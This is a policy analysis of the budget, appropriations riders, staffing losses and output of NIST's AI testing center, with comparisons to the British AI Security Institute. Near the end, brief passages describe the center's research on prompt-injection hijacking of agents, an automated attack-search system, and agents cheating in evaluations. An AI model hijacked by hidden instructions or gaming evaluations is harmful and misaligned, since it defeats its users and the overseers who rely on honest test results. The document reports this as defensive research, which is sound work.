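In their fiscal 2026 reports, both appropriations committees wanted the center to test advanced models, but their priorities differed. The House committee tied the whole $10 million to the national security capabilities of Chinese and American frontier systems. It directed NIST to compare the two countries' models, estimate the gap between them, look for vulnerabilities and forecast China's future capabilities. It also directed NIST to assess Chinese attempts to exploit American models to develop China's own AI.

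The Senate Appropriations Committee put more emphasis on severe risks from any model. It directed NIST to prioritize testing for capabilities that could cause "large-scale catastrophic harm" and encouraged it to prepare to test the most capable models before release. In report language, "directs" is firmer than "encourages," so the committee gave the weaker instruction for pre-release testing, the center's best-known activity. The committee also directed NIST to assess models from foreign adversaries and to publish regular unclassified assessments.

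Both appropriations committees still referred to AI safety after Commerce Secretary Lutnick removed the word "safety" from the office's name in June 2025. The Senate report put the center's money under the heading "AI Safety Testing and Evaluations," and the House report told NIST to keep developing voluntary standards and test methods for "AI alignment, safety, and risk mitigation."

The final wording took the amount and the phrase about expanding NIST's AI efforts through the center from the House report, and the purpose, "to advance AI research, standards, and testing," from the Senate report. That purpose is much broader than the House's list of Chinese and American evaluations. NIST could comply by spending the whole amount on standards, so the wording would not have protected frontier testing if officials had adopted the standards-only approach that Kratsios favored that month.

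The more detailed instructions probably still applied as well, because explanatory statements for CJS bills customarily keep any instruction in the two committee reports that they do not contradict. If that practice applied, the White House's halt to the center's publications in June 2026 conflicted with the Senate committee's direction to publish regular assessments of foreign models. Senator Budd and others who objected to the halt could have cited that direction. NIST could have correctly answered that the direction had no legal force, but this might have displeased the committee that writes its budget.

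The House report also asked NIST to tell three House committees, within 90 days of enactment, what resources, staff and operational capability it needed to evaluate Chinese models and compare American ones with them. The Congressional Research Service records that the act was signed on 23 January 2026, so the deadline was 23 April. Two months later, Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment because nobody yet had a firm estimate.

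Either NIST did not deliver the report on time or the report did not settle the matter for him. The request covered only part of the center's work. The report was to go to the House Appropriations Committee, the Energy and Commerce Committee and the select committee on China, but not to the Science Committee, which was writing the codification bill.

### Limits on moving money and reorganizing offices

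The strongest protection for the center in the fiscal 2026 act is a rider that does not name it. Section 505 covers every agency in the CJS division of the act. It restricts reprogramming, which means moving money from one use to another within the same account. An agency must notify the House and Senate Appropriations Committees 30 days before a reprogramming that would:

- create or eliminate a program, project or activity;
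- move an office or its employees;
- reorganize or rename an office;
- add more than $500,000 or 5 percent to an existing program, whichever is less;
- cut a program's funding or staff by 5 percent.

The final act has the tighter limits described in the Senate report. The House committee's report described looser ones, with 15 days' notice and a 10 percent threshold.

Section 505 requires agencies to give notice but not to get permission. MeriTalk's summary of the package said that agencies needed congressional approval, which fits the explanatory statement better than the act. According to Federal Budget IQ, the statement says that any program listed in it "shall not be subject to reductions or reprogramming without prior approval of the Committees." That demand cannot legally bind agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Controls of Agency Decisions* explains that in *INS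 v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down committee vetoes along with every other form of legislative veto. To control an agency's decision, Congress must pass a bill in both chambers and send it to the President.

Agencies often accept committee approval anyway, because the alternative may be worse for them. In 1984, President Reagan announced that he would disregard such requirements in a spending bill. House appropriators replied that they could remove the approval procedure and leave NASA with fixed spending limits that only a new law could change. NASA's administrator, James Beggs, offered to keep the procedure informally by moving the limits into a committee report and seeking approval before exceeding them. An administration less worried about its relations with appropriators could refuse such a bargain.

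How much section 505 helps the center depends on whether the center counts as a "program, project, or activity." The act does not specify how to divide NIST's laboratory account into programs. The Senate Appropriations Committee defined reprogramming as a change from the specific purposes in the bill and its explanatory statement. The explanatory statement names the center, so there is a good argument that the center counts.

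If it does, the threshold for a cut is low. Five percent of $10 million is $500,000, roughly the cost of two or three experienced employees with benefits. In an office of 20 people, losing one would reach the staffing threshold. The threshold for increases is just as low, so if the extra $1 million in NIST's figures came from other laboratory programs, it may have required notice too.

NIST could instead treat its AI work as one program. It lists $56.0 million for AI in fiscal 2026, so a 5 percent cut would be $2.8 million. NIST could take more than a quarter of the center's ceiling before reaching that threshold. If it gave the same amount to another AI team, the program's total would not change. NIST could also argue that it had not changed the purpose of any money, because a budget of $4 million falls within the ceiling of "up to $10,000,000."

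Congress might not notice a gradual cut. Section 507 of the act requires quarterly reports on unspent balances, but only for whole accounts, so the center's money would be part of a single figure for NIST's laboratories. The spending plan required by section 528 could show more because it must be at least as detailed as the fiscal 2024 plans, but that requirement would help only if those plans had a separate line for the institute.

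Section 505 is a stronger check on an open attempt to close or reorganize the center. Its phrase "reorganizes or renames offices" applies even if an office has no budget line of its own. If the department used a reprogramming to merge the center into another NIST laboratory, it would have to tell appropriators a month ahead. Members would then have time to object, call the secretary or add a prohibition to the next spending bill, but the notice would not let the committees stop the merger themselves.

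The administration's renaming of the center this autumn and its plan to move three senior officials to the White House come close to these limits, which the continuing resolution generally extended. Section 505 lists both "renames offices" and "relocates an office or employees." But it applies only to changes made "through a reprogramming of funds," and a new name costs little. The department could argue that it had not reprogrammed anything, or satisfy the rule with a letter that the public might never see.

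Another rider, section 512, prohibits transferring money from the act to another federal agency unless an appropriations act allows it. The White House might borrow some of the center's staff, but NIST could not transfer the center's $10 million with them without that permission.

A separate request covers notice of large layoffs. The House committee wanted 30 days and the Senate committee wanted 90, and the request in the final statement is for 45, according to Federal Budget IQ. This is also report language, so a department that gave less notice would not violate the appropriations act.

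No rider in NIST's paragraphs or in Title V, the general provisions for the whole CJS division, names the center. None sets a minimum for its staff or budget, prohibits its closure or requires it to test a particular kind of model. Some general riders may slow its work slightly. Section 514, for example, requires the Commerce Department to review supply-chain risks before buying certain sensitive computer systems, which could delay purchases for secure testing.

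Congress could give the center firmer protection without codifying it. Appropriators could add a clause to NIST's laboratory paragraph reserving "not less than $10,000,000" for the center, much as they already do for the program that advises small manufacturers. But NIST's laboratory money does not expire, so the agency could reserve the full $10 million and take several years to spend it.

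## What the 2025 budget proposals did to NIST

In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting NIST's budget by more than a quarter. Congress rejected most of the proposal in January 2026, but by then more than 700 people had left the agency. The final act raised NIST's total funding well above the previous year's but slightly reduced funding for its laboratories. Readers can mistake the proposed cut for an enacted one, or the larger total for a recovery, when an account doesn't separate these events.

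### What the administration asked for

The administration released its fiscal 2026 proposal in two stages, starting on 2 May 2025, when OMB director Russell Vought sent Congress an outline of recommended changes. According to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025), the outline would have cut $325 million from NIST on the grounds that the agency's awards had advanced a "radical climate agenda." The White House also promised to maintain AI research funding "at key agencies," without saying whether NIST was one of them. Axios noted that level funding is a cut after inflation, and found no mention of the AI Safety Institute, as the center was still called, in the proposal.

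The *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* requested $831.9 million for NIST. It would have cut laboratory funding by $150.0 million, to $707.2 million. NIST planned to end its greenhouse gas measurements program and the Baldrige program, which gives a national award for well-run organizations. It would also have reduced or ended work on atomic spectroscopy, firearm forensics, biophysics, health science, nanomaterials and environmental measurement, scaled back its neutron research center, and cut central computing funds for network upgrades.

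Climate research probably accounts for little of the $325 million. More than half of that sum, $175 million, was the entire budget of the program that advises small manufacturers. The greenhouse gas program was one of several items in a $20.7 million reduction, and NIST gave no separate figure for it.

In the submission, the administration requested no increase for any program, including AI. It called AI a priority and argued that cuts elsewhere would let NIST invest in such fields. But the justification for the STRS account gives no amount for AI and does not mention the center, which is also missing from the agency's organization charts. The administration therefore proposed neither to close the center nor to protect a particular sum for it. NIST's managers would have had to decide how much AI work to fund from a laboratory budget cut by 17.5 percent.

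### Why the same cut is both $628 million and $325 million

Both figures are correct, but they start from different years. NIST compared the request with fiscal 2024, when Congress gave the agency $1,460.0 million. In the table attached to Vought's letter, the Office of Management and Budget (2025) compared it with fiscal 2025, when NIST's total was $1,157.0 million. The difference between the two totals is the $303.1 million in earmarks that NIST received in fiscal 2024 and lost under the full-year continuing resolution.

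| Part of the reduction (millions of dollars) | Measured from fiscal 2024 | Measured from fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory funding | 150.0 | 150.0 |
| Program for small manufacturers | 175.0 | 175.0 |
| Earmarks | 303.1 | 0 |
| Total | 628.1 | 325.0 |

The $325 million better measures what NIST stood to lose, because the earmarks were already gone when the administration made its proposal. The most relevant number for the center is the $150.0 million cut to laboratory funding, which is the same whichever of the two years is the starting point.

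### Dismissals, buyouts and the hiring freeze

The administration began reducing NIST's staff before it published a budget. On 19 February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees were expecting dismissal and that the cuts would gut the AI Safety Institute. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* explained that probationary employees are typically in their first year or two on the job, though some are longer-serving staff who were recently promoted. The institute was 15 months old, so many of its staff were probably on probation. On 20 February, Fortune (2025) wrote that NIST might fire as many as 500 of its roughly 3,400 employees and that the institute seemed to be "effectively done for."

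The dismissals that followed were much smaller. On 3 March NIST fired 73 probationary employees, 42 of them in the offices that run the government's semiconductor programs. None were technical staff, according to Axios (2025). This suggests the institute kept its testers in this round, although it may have lost administrators.

The firings were legally doubtful. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) noted that a federal court in California had just ruled that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, could not order other agencies to fire people, though the ruling concerned a list of agencies that did not include NIST. *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a court eventually found the government's probationary firings illegal but did not order reinstatement for many of the people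 affected.

Far more people left in other ways, mainly by resigning or retiring. Under the deferred resignation program, employees who agreed to quit could stop working but stay on the payroll for months. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration's Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency* criticizes the administration for creating this program without congressional authorization. Agencies also offered early retirement and lump-sum payments, which older laws allowed. By May 2025, these offers and the probationary firings had reduced NIST's staff by about 420, according to a June 2025 presentation in the series that Gates and Szakal later gave together.

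The losses continued for the rest of the year. Using OPM data, Zhang found that more than 700 people left NIST in 2025 and that the agency shrank by 17 percent, compared with about 10 percent for the federal civilian workforce. Only about 80 of them had taken deferred resignation, although the data may have missed some who did. NIST completed no reductions in force, the formal procedure for layoffs. The Commerce Department issued layoff notices during the autumn shutdown, but a court and then the stopgap funding law temporarily blocked them.

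NIST could not easily replace the people who left. The administration froze federal hiring in January 2025, and the freeze was still in force when Zhang wrote in February 2026. New employees made up no more than 2 percent of the workforce at any of the science agencies she examined. GAO's *Agency Workforce Changes* lists exemptions for national security and public safety, and the director of OPM could grant others. The center's work on cyber and biological threats might qualify, but it is unclear whether NIST obtained an exemption for it.

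The Information Technology Laboratory, which does much of NIST's AI work outside the center, lost almost a quarter of its staff. Its director, Kevin Stine, said in January 2026 that about 89 people had left over the past year and 289 remained, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The laboratory's Computer Security Division has some of the people best placed to help the center judge a model's hacking abilities. It had 95 federal employees in February 2025 and had lost more than a fifth of them by May, including its chief, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

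There is no confirmed count of departures from the center itself, and it may have lost people it needed. But the February prediction that it would be gutted was wrong, since it went on to publish its DeepSeek evaluation and sign new agreements with developers.

### Positions and full-time equivalents

NIST's budget documents list staffing in positions and full-time equivalents (FTEs). A position is a job that NIST has approval to fill, whether or not anyone holds it. An FTE is one year of full-time work, so two people who each work full time for six months count as one FTE. If an employee leaves and NIST keeps the job open, FTEs fall while positions stay the same.

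The table shows both measures for the STRS account, from NIST's fiscal 2026 submission and NIST's fiscal 2027 submission.

| Measure | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025, actual | Fiscal 2026, requested | Fiscal 2026, after the final act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 2,793 | 2,675 | 2,214 | 2,450 |
| FTEs | 2,650 | 2,218 | 2,007 | 2,281 |
| FTEs per 100 positions | 95 | 83 | 91 | 93 |

In fiscal 2025, NIST's FTEs fell by 432, or 16 percent, but its positions fell by only 118 because NIST did not abolish most of the empty jobs. In fiscal 2026, it has 225 fewer positions but expects 63 more FTEs. It can do both by abolishing vacant jobs and filling more of the remaining ones. The fiscal 2026 request described part of this approach as the "strategic elimination of vacant positions."

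It would be misleading to look only at positions, which make NIST appear to be still shrinking quickly in fiscal 2026, or only at FTEs, which make it appear to have started recovering. The increase in FTEs is also only planned, and it understates how much hiring NIST would need to do. The fiscal 2025 figure of 2,218 FTEs is an average that includes the months before most people left, so NIST probably began fiscal 2026 with fewer staff than that. To average 2,281 over the year, it would have to hire a lot of people despite the freeze.

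AI was the only program in the account to gain positions, going from 81 to 93, and NIST expected AI FTEs to rise from 67 to 82. Core measurement work lost 120 positions, biotechnology 13 and quantum research 11. The figures do not show how many of the new AI positions went to the center. They also start in fiscal 2025, so NIST's AI staff may have shrunk earlier that year before growing again.

Funding and staffing do not always change together. For fiscal 2027, the administration proposes to take $145.1 million from laboratory programs other than AI without eliminating any positions. In quantum research and biotechnology, NIST would spend less on contracts, grants, supplies and equipment.

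### What Congress enacted in January 2026

The House subcommittee that wrote the first fiscal 2026 bill saved the program for small manufacturers but accepted the administration's full cut to NIST's laboratories. MeriTalk reported in July 2025 that the subcommittee's members had decided to "toss aside" the administration's proposal and raise NIST's budget by nearly $123 million. But $273 million of the proposed $980 million for STRS was for earmarks, which left about $707 million for the laboratories, almost exactly what the administration had requested.

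The Senate committee's bill was much better for the laboratories. Its STRS total included only $149 million in earmarks by the American Ceramic Society's count, which left roughly $850 million for NIST's own research. The final act provided a similar amount, $843.9 million. Negotiators restored $136.7 million of the $150.0 million the administration wanted to cut from the laboratories, or about nine-tenths.

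They also seem to have kept most of the earmarks from both bills. The two committees had proposed about $422 million in STRS earmarks between them, and the final act contained $405.3 million. It also included the roughly $258 million in construction earmarks from the Senate bill. This would explain why the compromise gave NIST a larger total than either chamber had proposed.

Amounts below are in millions of dollars, from Gates and Szakal, and may not add up exactly because of rounding.

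| Part of NIST's budget | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory funding | 857.2 | 843.9 | −13.3 |
| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 212.0 | 0 |
| Maintenance and repair of NIST's buildings | 87.8 | 128.0 | +40.2 |
| Earmarks | 0 | 663.2 | +663.2 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | +690.2 |

NIST's total budget rose by 60 percent, but earmarks made up 96 percent of the increase. Recipients include the University of Kansas Cancer Center and a biomedical research and training center at Hood College in Maryland, according to the consultancy Strategic Partnerships. Without earmarks, NIST's budget grew by about $27 million, or 2 percent, and all of that growth was for buildings. NIST plans to spend it on repairs such as new roofs and on modernizing the plant that heats and cools its main campus. Researchers need working buildings, but none of this money funds tests or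 the staff who run them.

NIST's laboratory funding in fiscal 2026 was the lowest of the four years from fiscal 2023 to 2026, even though its total funding was the highest. The fiscal 2023 total was $1,627.3 million.

FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reported that both parties claimed success. Senator Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, celebrated the rejection of "draconian" cuts. Representative Tom Cole, the House committee's Republican chairman, said the package supported Trump's effort to control spending. Murray was largely right about NIST, since the laboratories kept more than 98 percent of their funding. But the Senate Democrats' summary described nearly $1.3 billion as money for research advances in fields including AI, when about a third of it was earmarks.

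The American Institute of Physics, which tracks science budgets, generally leaves earmarks out of the charts in *FY2026 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2025) because Congress has put so many into NIST's budget. Stine, whose laboratory would be affected by the $13.3 million reduction, called the final bill "relatively good numbers" compared with the other proposals he had seen, according to CyberScoop.

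### How much capacity NIST lost anyway

The administration's fiscal 2026 request would have reduced the laboratories' staff by 643 FTEs from the fiscal 2024 level. By the end of fiscal 2025, staffing had already fallen by 432 FTEs, two-thirds of that reduction, although Congress had not cut laboratory funding in the meantime. If NIST meets its fiscal 2026 hiring plan, staffing will still be 369 FTEs below the fiscal 2024 level, more than half of the reduction that Congress nominally rejected.

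The budget proposal did not cause most of NIST's staff losses. About 420 people had left by May 2025, and the firings and buyout offers behind many of those departures began before the outline came out. The proposal may have encouraged some later departures. A scientist whose program was listed for elimination had good reason to look for another job, and might have found one long before Congress decided to keep the program. But ordinary retirements and the wider pressure on federal workers would have continued without the proposal, and the published figures cannot separate these causes.

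Congress's final act still left NIST with a staffing plan that has 274 more FTEs than the administration requested. NIST will also have the money to add staff if it can hire again, whereas under the request it would have had to shrink further.

NIST can restore a research grant within months of getting the money, but it may need years to replace a team that knew how to run a difficult test. Axios noted in March 2025 that technical staff who had been through the upheaval might not want to return to government, because private employers need their skills. This is especially true of AI testers, whom Kratsios later said the government struggled to recruit.

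The clearest example of lost capacity at NIST is in its encryption work. NIST and a Canadian agency check the cryptography in products their governments buy, and the 30 most recent checks took an average of 348 days. NIST has cut its backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, but the program's manager, David Hawes, said the queue would be much shorter without the recent departures, according to CyberScoop. The center's work also depends on a small number of specialists, although no official has described similar delays there.

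The uncommitted balance in NIST's STRS account also grew, from $51.2 million at the start of fiscal 2025 to $81.0 million at the end, according to NIST. Salaries no longer paid to departed staff probably explain some of the increase. Late decisions probably contributed too, since in June Szakal's presentation still gave only an estimated time for congressional approval of that year's spending plan. NIST can spend the money later, but it can no longer run pre-release tests on models that came out in 2025.

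There is less evidence that managers held back spending because they feared the proposed cuts, though they had reason to. For eight months they had to plan for laboratory funding between $707 million and about $850 million. If they had filled a permanent job expecting the higher figure, they could have been unable to pay for it at the lower one. The decision to remove vacant positions in fiscal 2026 is consistent with such caution, but it also fits the administration's broader aim of a smaller workforce. Stine said the constraints had forced his laboratory to concentrate on fewer priorities, with emerging technologies at the top, so this kind of caution would hurt other programs before it hurt AI.

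These losses weaken the argument that only appropriations limit the center. In fiscal 2025 the laboratories received the same amount as the year before but lost 16 percent of their staff time, and the AI program left a quarter of its appropriation uncommitted. More money would have helped little while the administration prevented NIST from hiring.

A statute for the center would probably not have prevented the losses either, because it could not have stopped the center's employees from resigning or specialists elsewhere in NIST from retiring early. Congress would have needed to exempt the center's posts explicitly to protect them from a hiring freeze, because the special hiring powers in H.R. 9363 would not clearly override a president's order to stop hiring.

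The administration has since proposed another cut of almost the same size. Excluding earmarks, NIST's budget would fall by $329.9 million in fiscal 2027, from $1,183.9 million to $854.0 million, according to Gates and Szakal. House appropriators have again proposed laboratory funding close to the administration's figure, and this time the Senate has not yet published its own figure for the laboratories.

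## What the center's money buys

At the prices in NIST's fiscal 2027 budget request, $10 million a year pays for about 21 people and their computing, contracts and equipment. This estimate is rough because NIST's budget documents do not list the center's staff separately. The 2027 request is the best basis for it, since NIST priced 34 new jobs individually.

### How many people work there

NIST reports 93 approved positions for its AI program as a whole in fiscal 2026 and says the program would have 127 if Congress granted the full request. The center gets $11.0 million of the program's $56.0 million. If it had the same share of the 93 positions, it would have about 18. The center does not appear on either organization chart in the submission, even the one that reflects a reorganization NIST notified Congress about in April 2026.

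Transformer's comparison with Britain implies a slightly larger office. It reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has more than three times the center's staff, and the institute has just over 100 technical employees. If Transformer was comparing technical staff, the center has about 30 at most. Some of them could be visiting researchers or people on loan, who would not hold NIST positions.

The center probably has between 18 and 30 people, but it is unclear whether it has grown since 2024. The Associated Press reported in November that the center had lost staff but did not say how many.

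### The fiscal 2027 request, job by job

The request would raise the center's budget from $11.0 million to about $27 million, or $28.0 million by Gates and Szakal's broader count. It includes $16.053 million and 34 positions for growth.

Fourteen of the 34 jobs are for AI research scientists, research engineers and evaluation scientists. Two are for senior specialists in offensive hacking and two for physical scientists, who would presumably help with chemical threats. The rest include computer scientists, data scientists, IT specialists, an "AI standards architect," and five managers, analysts and support staff.

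| Use of the $16.053 million | Amount (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | $3.7 | 23% |
| Benefits | $1.4 | 9% |
| Research and development contracts | $3.0 | 18% |
| Other services and equipment maintenance | $3.0 | 19% |
| Equipment and supplies | $2.1 | 13% |
| Communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges | $1.9 | 12% |
| Grants | $0.8 | 5% |
| Travel, transportation and printing | $0.1 | 1% |

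Pay and benefits make up less than a third of the increase. Computing has no budget line of its own, so how much would go to it is uncertain. The lines for communications, equipment and equipment maintenance come to $4.1 million, and some of the contract money could also pay for cloud services.

Dividing $16.053 million by 34 gives about $472,000 a position. The table applies that figure and three alternatives to the center's recent $10 million, the $20 million in Obernolte's bill, the request, and the $100 million he would prefer.

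| Method | Cost per job | $10 million | $20 million | $27 million | $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested increase divided by 34 positions | $472,000 | 21 | 42 | 57 | 212 |
| The same, with every job filled all year | $522,000 | 19 | 38 | 52 | 192 |
| NIST's whole AI program in fiscal 2026, divided by 93 positions | $602,000 | 17 | 33 | 45 | 166 |
| Requested increase divided by 25 full-time equivalents | $642,000 | 16 | 31 | 42 | 156 |

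The $472,000 figure is a little too low for a permanent job. NIST assumed that hiring would take time and leave the new jobs empty for about a quarter of the first year, so it counted the 34 positions as 25 full-time equivalents and reduced the salary bill by $1.2 million. Once every job was filled, salaries and benefits would cost about $1.7 million more a year. NIST would then need a larger appropriation or have to cut something else, such as contracts.

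Dividing by 25 full-time equivalents instead overstates what each person would cost later, because it spreads a full year of contracts and equipment over an office that is still hiring.

A more basic problem is that the request covers the cost of adding jobs. The center already has managers, agreements with companies and some test software, so each of the next 34 people may cost less than each of the first 20 did. The average for NIST's whole AI program avoids this problem, but it includes grants and laboratory work that have little to do with testing frontier models.

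The calculation also assumes that all 34 people would work in the center. NIST's description of the increase, which covers only the center, supports this. The House Science Committee describes the jobs more loosely, as positions for AI-related activities. If some of the jobs went to other parts of NIST, the center would get fewer people for the same money.

A reasonable range is 17 to 21 people for $10 million and 33 to 42 for $20 million. The range for $100 million, 166 to 212, is much less reliable because a center ten times as large would probably spend its money differently, perhaps with far more computing for each tester.

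### What NIST plans to pay

The salaries in the request are modest for people who can attack a frontier model. NIST budgeted $143,913 each for most of the jobs and $169,279 each for the ten most senior ones, including one of the two hacking specialists. The higher figure is well below the ordinary federal limit of just under $200,000. These are standard budgeting rates, so NIST may be able to offer a particular candidate more.

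NIST's managers know recruitment is a problem. In March they asked the agency's outside advisory committee how NIST could recruit talented AI researchers faster.

Higher salaries would cost fairly little compared with the rest of the request. Suppose Congress passed H.R. 9363 and NIST paid 15 of the 34 new employees, including the ten senior staff, about $290,000 each, the most the bill would allow. Salaries would then rise by about $1.9 million, or 12 percent of the requested increase. NIST could probably cover that by buying fewer outside services.

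The same raise would take almost a fifth of an office's $10 million budget, so a statute allowing higher pay would be easiest to use after the appropriation had grown.

### Seventeen assignments and no new money

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It recommends more than 90 actions for federal agencies and names NIST in over 25 of them. By December the center was looking for outside experts to help it carry out 17 assignments under the plan, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. The center had a staff of about 20.

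The plan, a policy document, could not provide any money. The following January, Congress kept the center's funding ceiling at $10 million, and the appropriations committees added instructions about Chinese models and catastrophic risks. The table shows some of the main tasks and NIST's progress on them by late March 2026, according to its presentation that month.

| Task | Who wanted it | Progress by late March 2026 |
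|---|---|---|
| Evaluate Chinese frontier models | Action Plan and both appropriations committees | Published work on DeepSeek's models, including their repetition of Chinese Communist Party narratives |
| Build and maintain national security tests | Action Plan and Senate appropriators | Testing with other agencies for hacking, chemical and biological risks |
| Write guidelines for agencies that evaluate AI | Action Plan | Draft guidelines open for public comment |
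| Create security standards for AI data centers | Action Plan | Plans for a workshop, a study of gaps and a first draft |
| Develop AI standards for particular industries | Action Plan | Pilot projects in design and online roundtables on barriers to adoption |

The center shares some of this work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and other agencies. It has also taken on jobs outside the plan. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, says the center agreed in March to give it tools and advice for testing AI models in real federal workflows. The center is also still industry's main contact in government, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

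These tasks require the same few specialists. Someone who can design a good hacking test is also well suited to write guidelines on securing AI agents, or to read the roughly 400 responses to the center's request for public advice on that subject. The roundtables need less technical skill but still take staff time.

The administration justifies the proposed fiscal 2027 increase partly by the "rapidly expanding demands" on the center. Until Congress provides the money, managers have to decide which assignments to do slowly or badly.

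### Help that does not appear in the budget

The center can do more than its budget suggests because other organizations pay for part of its work. Their most valuable contribution is probably access to unreleased models, which the center could not buy on the open market at any price. NIST's budget tables do not include a value for this access.

Outside evaluators and universities give the center private test questions and data. Its partners include Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats. More than 290 organizations belong to NIST's AI consortium. A test of biological knowledge can take experts months to write, so borrowing one could save a small office a large share of its yearly budget.

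Other agencies supply experts too. The center leads a task force on testing AI for national security risks, with members from the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health, the Pentagon and the departments of Energy and Homeland Security. These agencies have experts on nuclear weapons, pathogens and classified cyber operations, and the center would struggle to hire its own.

Some people also work with the center without taking a federal job. NIST offered guest researcher arrangements as well as ordinary hiring in its call for experts, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. If a guest's university or employer keeps paying their salary, the center spends little on them beyond computing and supervision.

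NIST also pays for related research outside the center. While Gina Raimondo was commerce secretary, it awarded Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a joint center on testing AI. There is no sign that this money came from the $10 million a year allotted to NIST's own center.

This help lets a small office do work that would otherwise need a much larger one, but the center does not control it. A company can limit access, and an agency can recall its experts when it needs them. The center's own staff can also be sent to work elsewhere. The reported plan to have three senior officials work from the White House would remove about a seventh of the center's 21-person staff, even if NIST kept paying their salaries.

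### Comparison with the British institute

The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. That is eight times the $11.0 million NIST lists for the center, which matches the Associated Press's estimate that the center has one-eighth of the institute's funding. Transformer's ratio of almost six is lower because it includes part of the center's modernization loan.

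The two offices do different work, so the ratio of their budgets exaggerates the gap in testing. The British institute also studies how to control AI systems that may not behave as intended, how AI influences people's views and how society can become more resilient. It can mobilize more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers, though it does not say over how many years. Even if the £15 million all came out of one year's budget, the institute would have about $68 million left, or six times the center's funding.

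No published figures separate the institute's spending on testing from its spending on other research. If only half of its budget went to work that the center also does, that half would still be about $44 million, four times what the center has for all its duties. The center also spends time on voluntary standards and on helping American industry adopt AI.

The comparison understates the British advantage in access to computing. The institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, which appears to be separate from its £66 million. The center would have to buy or borrow most of its computing.

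Judging by British costs, NIST's figure of $472,000 a position may also be too low for a large, mature office. The British institute spends roughly $880,000 for each of its 100 or so technical staff, or about $680,000 excluding grants. NIST's request comes to about $554,000 for each of the 29 technical jobs on its list. The British figure is higher partly because the institute's budget also pays for policy and operations teams. But at $880,000 each, $100 million would support only about 114 technical staff, compared with about 180 at NIST's rate.

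The institute has produced a lot with this money. The British science department (DSIT, 2026) reported that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and published its first report on trends in frontier AI. Other evaluators, including the center, can use the institute's free testing software, Inspect. DSIT also claimed that the institute is the world's leading government office of its kind, but that claim deserves some caution because DSIT was describing its own institute.

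The center also benefits from British spending. According to NIST, it has an agreement to cooperate with the British institute, and the two have carried out at least one joint exercise. Computer Weekly reported in July that the institute is due to move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The move may change the institute's budget.

### Whether output has followed money

The center has produced useful tools on a small budget. To study hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, its staff built a copy of an office software suite from scratch and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They published early results in January 2025, when the center was still the institute, and released an improved version of the code.

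The staff later built a system that searches for attacks automatically. It tries many attacks, keeps and varies the ones that work best, and measures how much effort it takes to break a model. Ordinary security tests often use a fixed set of attacks, so they tend to overestimate how well a model would resist an attacker who adapts. Once the system exists, testing another model should cost less than testing the first.

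The center has also published research on how agents cheat in evaluations, and documents on statistical methods and monitoring AI after release. Congress capped its funding at $10 million throughout this period. Because the budget varied so little, the record can't show whether more money would have produced more work.

It is hard to tell how much the $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund increased the office's output. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) described the money as support for the institute's growth, and NIST's director at the time said it would speed up the development of testing capabilities. But only part of the money is visible in NIST's accounts, and the office changed its priorities a year later, so any increase in output could have come from either the money or the new priorities.

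NIST forecasts what a larger budget would produce, measured by the number of published reports from rapid testing and evaluation of frontier models.

| Fiscal year | With the increase | Without the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8 | 4 |
| 2028 | 10 | 4 |
| 2029 to 2031, each year | 12 | 5 |

From fiscal 2029, after a slower first year, the center would publish about 2.4 times as many reports with about 2.5 times as much money. NIST set these targets to justify its request. They exclude guidelines, standards and help for other agencies, and a two-page summary counts the same as a long study.

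Still, the lower targets show how little the center can publish at its current size. Five leading American developers have agreements with it, so four reports a year would not cover even one model from each, and Congress also wants reports on Chinese models.

Published reports have also become a poor measure of the center's work. The center kept testing models internally after the White House told it in June to stop publishing, according to the Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times. Its budget did not change after the order.

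NIST could give Congress better evidence. For each quarter, it could report how many people worked in the center and who paid them, what the center spent on computing, and how many models it tested before and after release. It could also report how long each test took once the center had access to the model. None of this would reveal a weakness in any model, so NIST could release it even if the test results stayed secret.

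The most useful figure would be the number of models the center could have tested but did not, with the reason for each. If the usual reason was a lack of staff or computing power, appropriators would have a strong case for a larger budget. If the center had tested nearly everything the companies offered, better access would probably help it more than extra money.

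## What happened to offices with a statute but no money, and the reverse

The AI center has never had a statute, so evidence of what one would do for it has to come from other offices. Congress has at times given an office a statute without money, or money without a statute, and in those cases the money mattered more. A statute did not keep an office open after Congress stopped funding it, though it sometimes changed what existing staff worked on.

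| Case | Legal basis | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Its own statute since 1972 | None since it closed in 1995 | No work since then |
| Technology assessment at GAO | Report language, as of 2020 | $500,000 for a trial in fiscal 2002, more later | 16 assessments by 2019 |
| NIST's AI work | 2020 act | $51.0 million of an authorized $93.7 million in fiscal 2025 | Published its AI risk framework; AI budget well below the authorized level |
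| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | Its own statute since 1988 | $175 million a year, some of it paid late | Layoffs and hiring freezes at local centers |
| The AI center | NIST's general powers | Up to $10 million a year | Tests models with about 20 staff |

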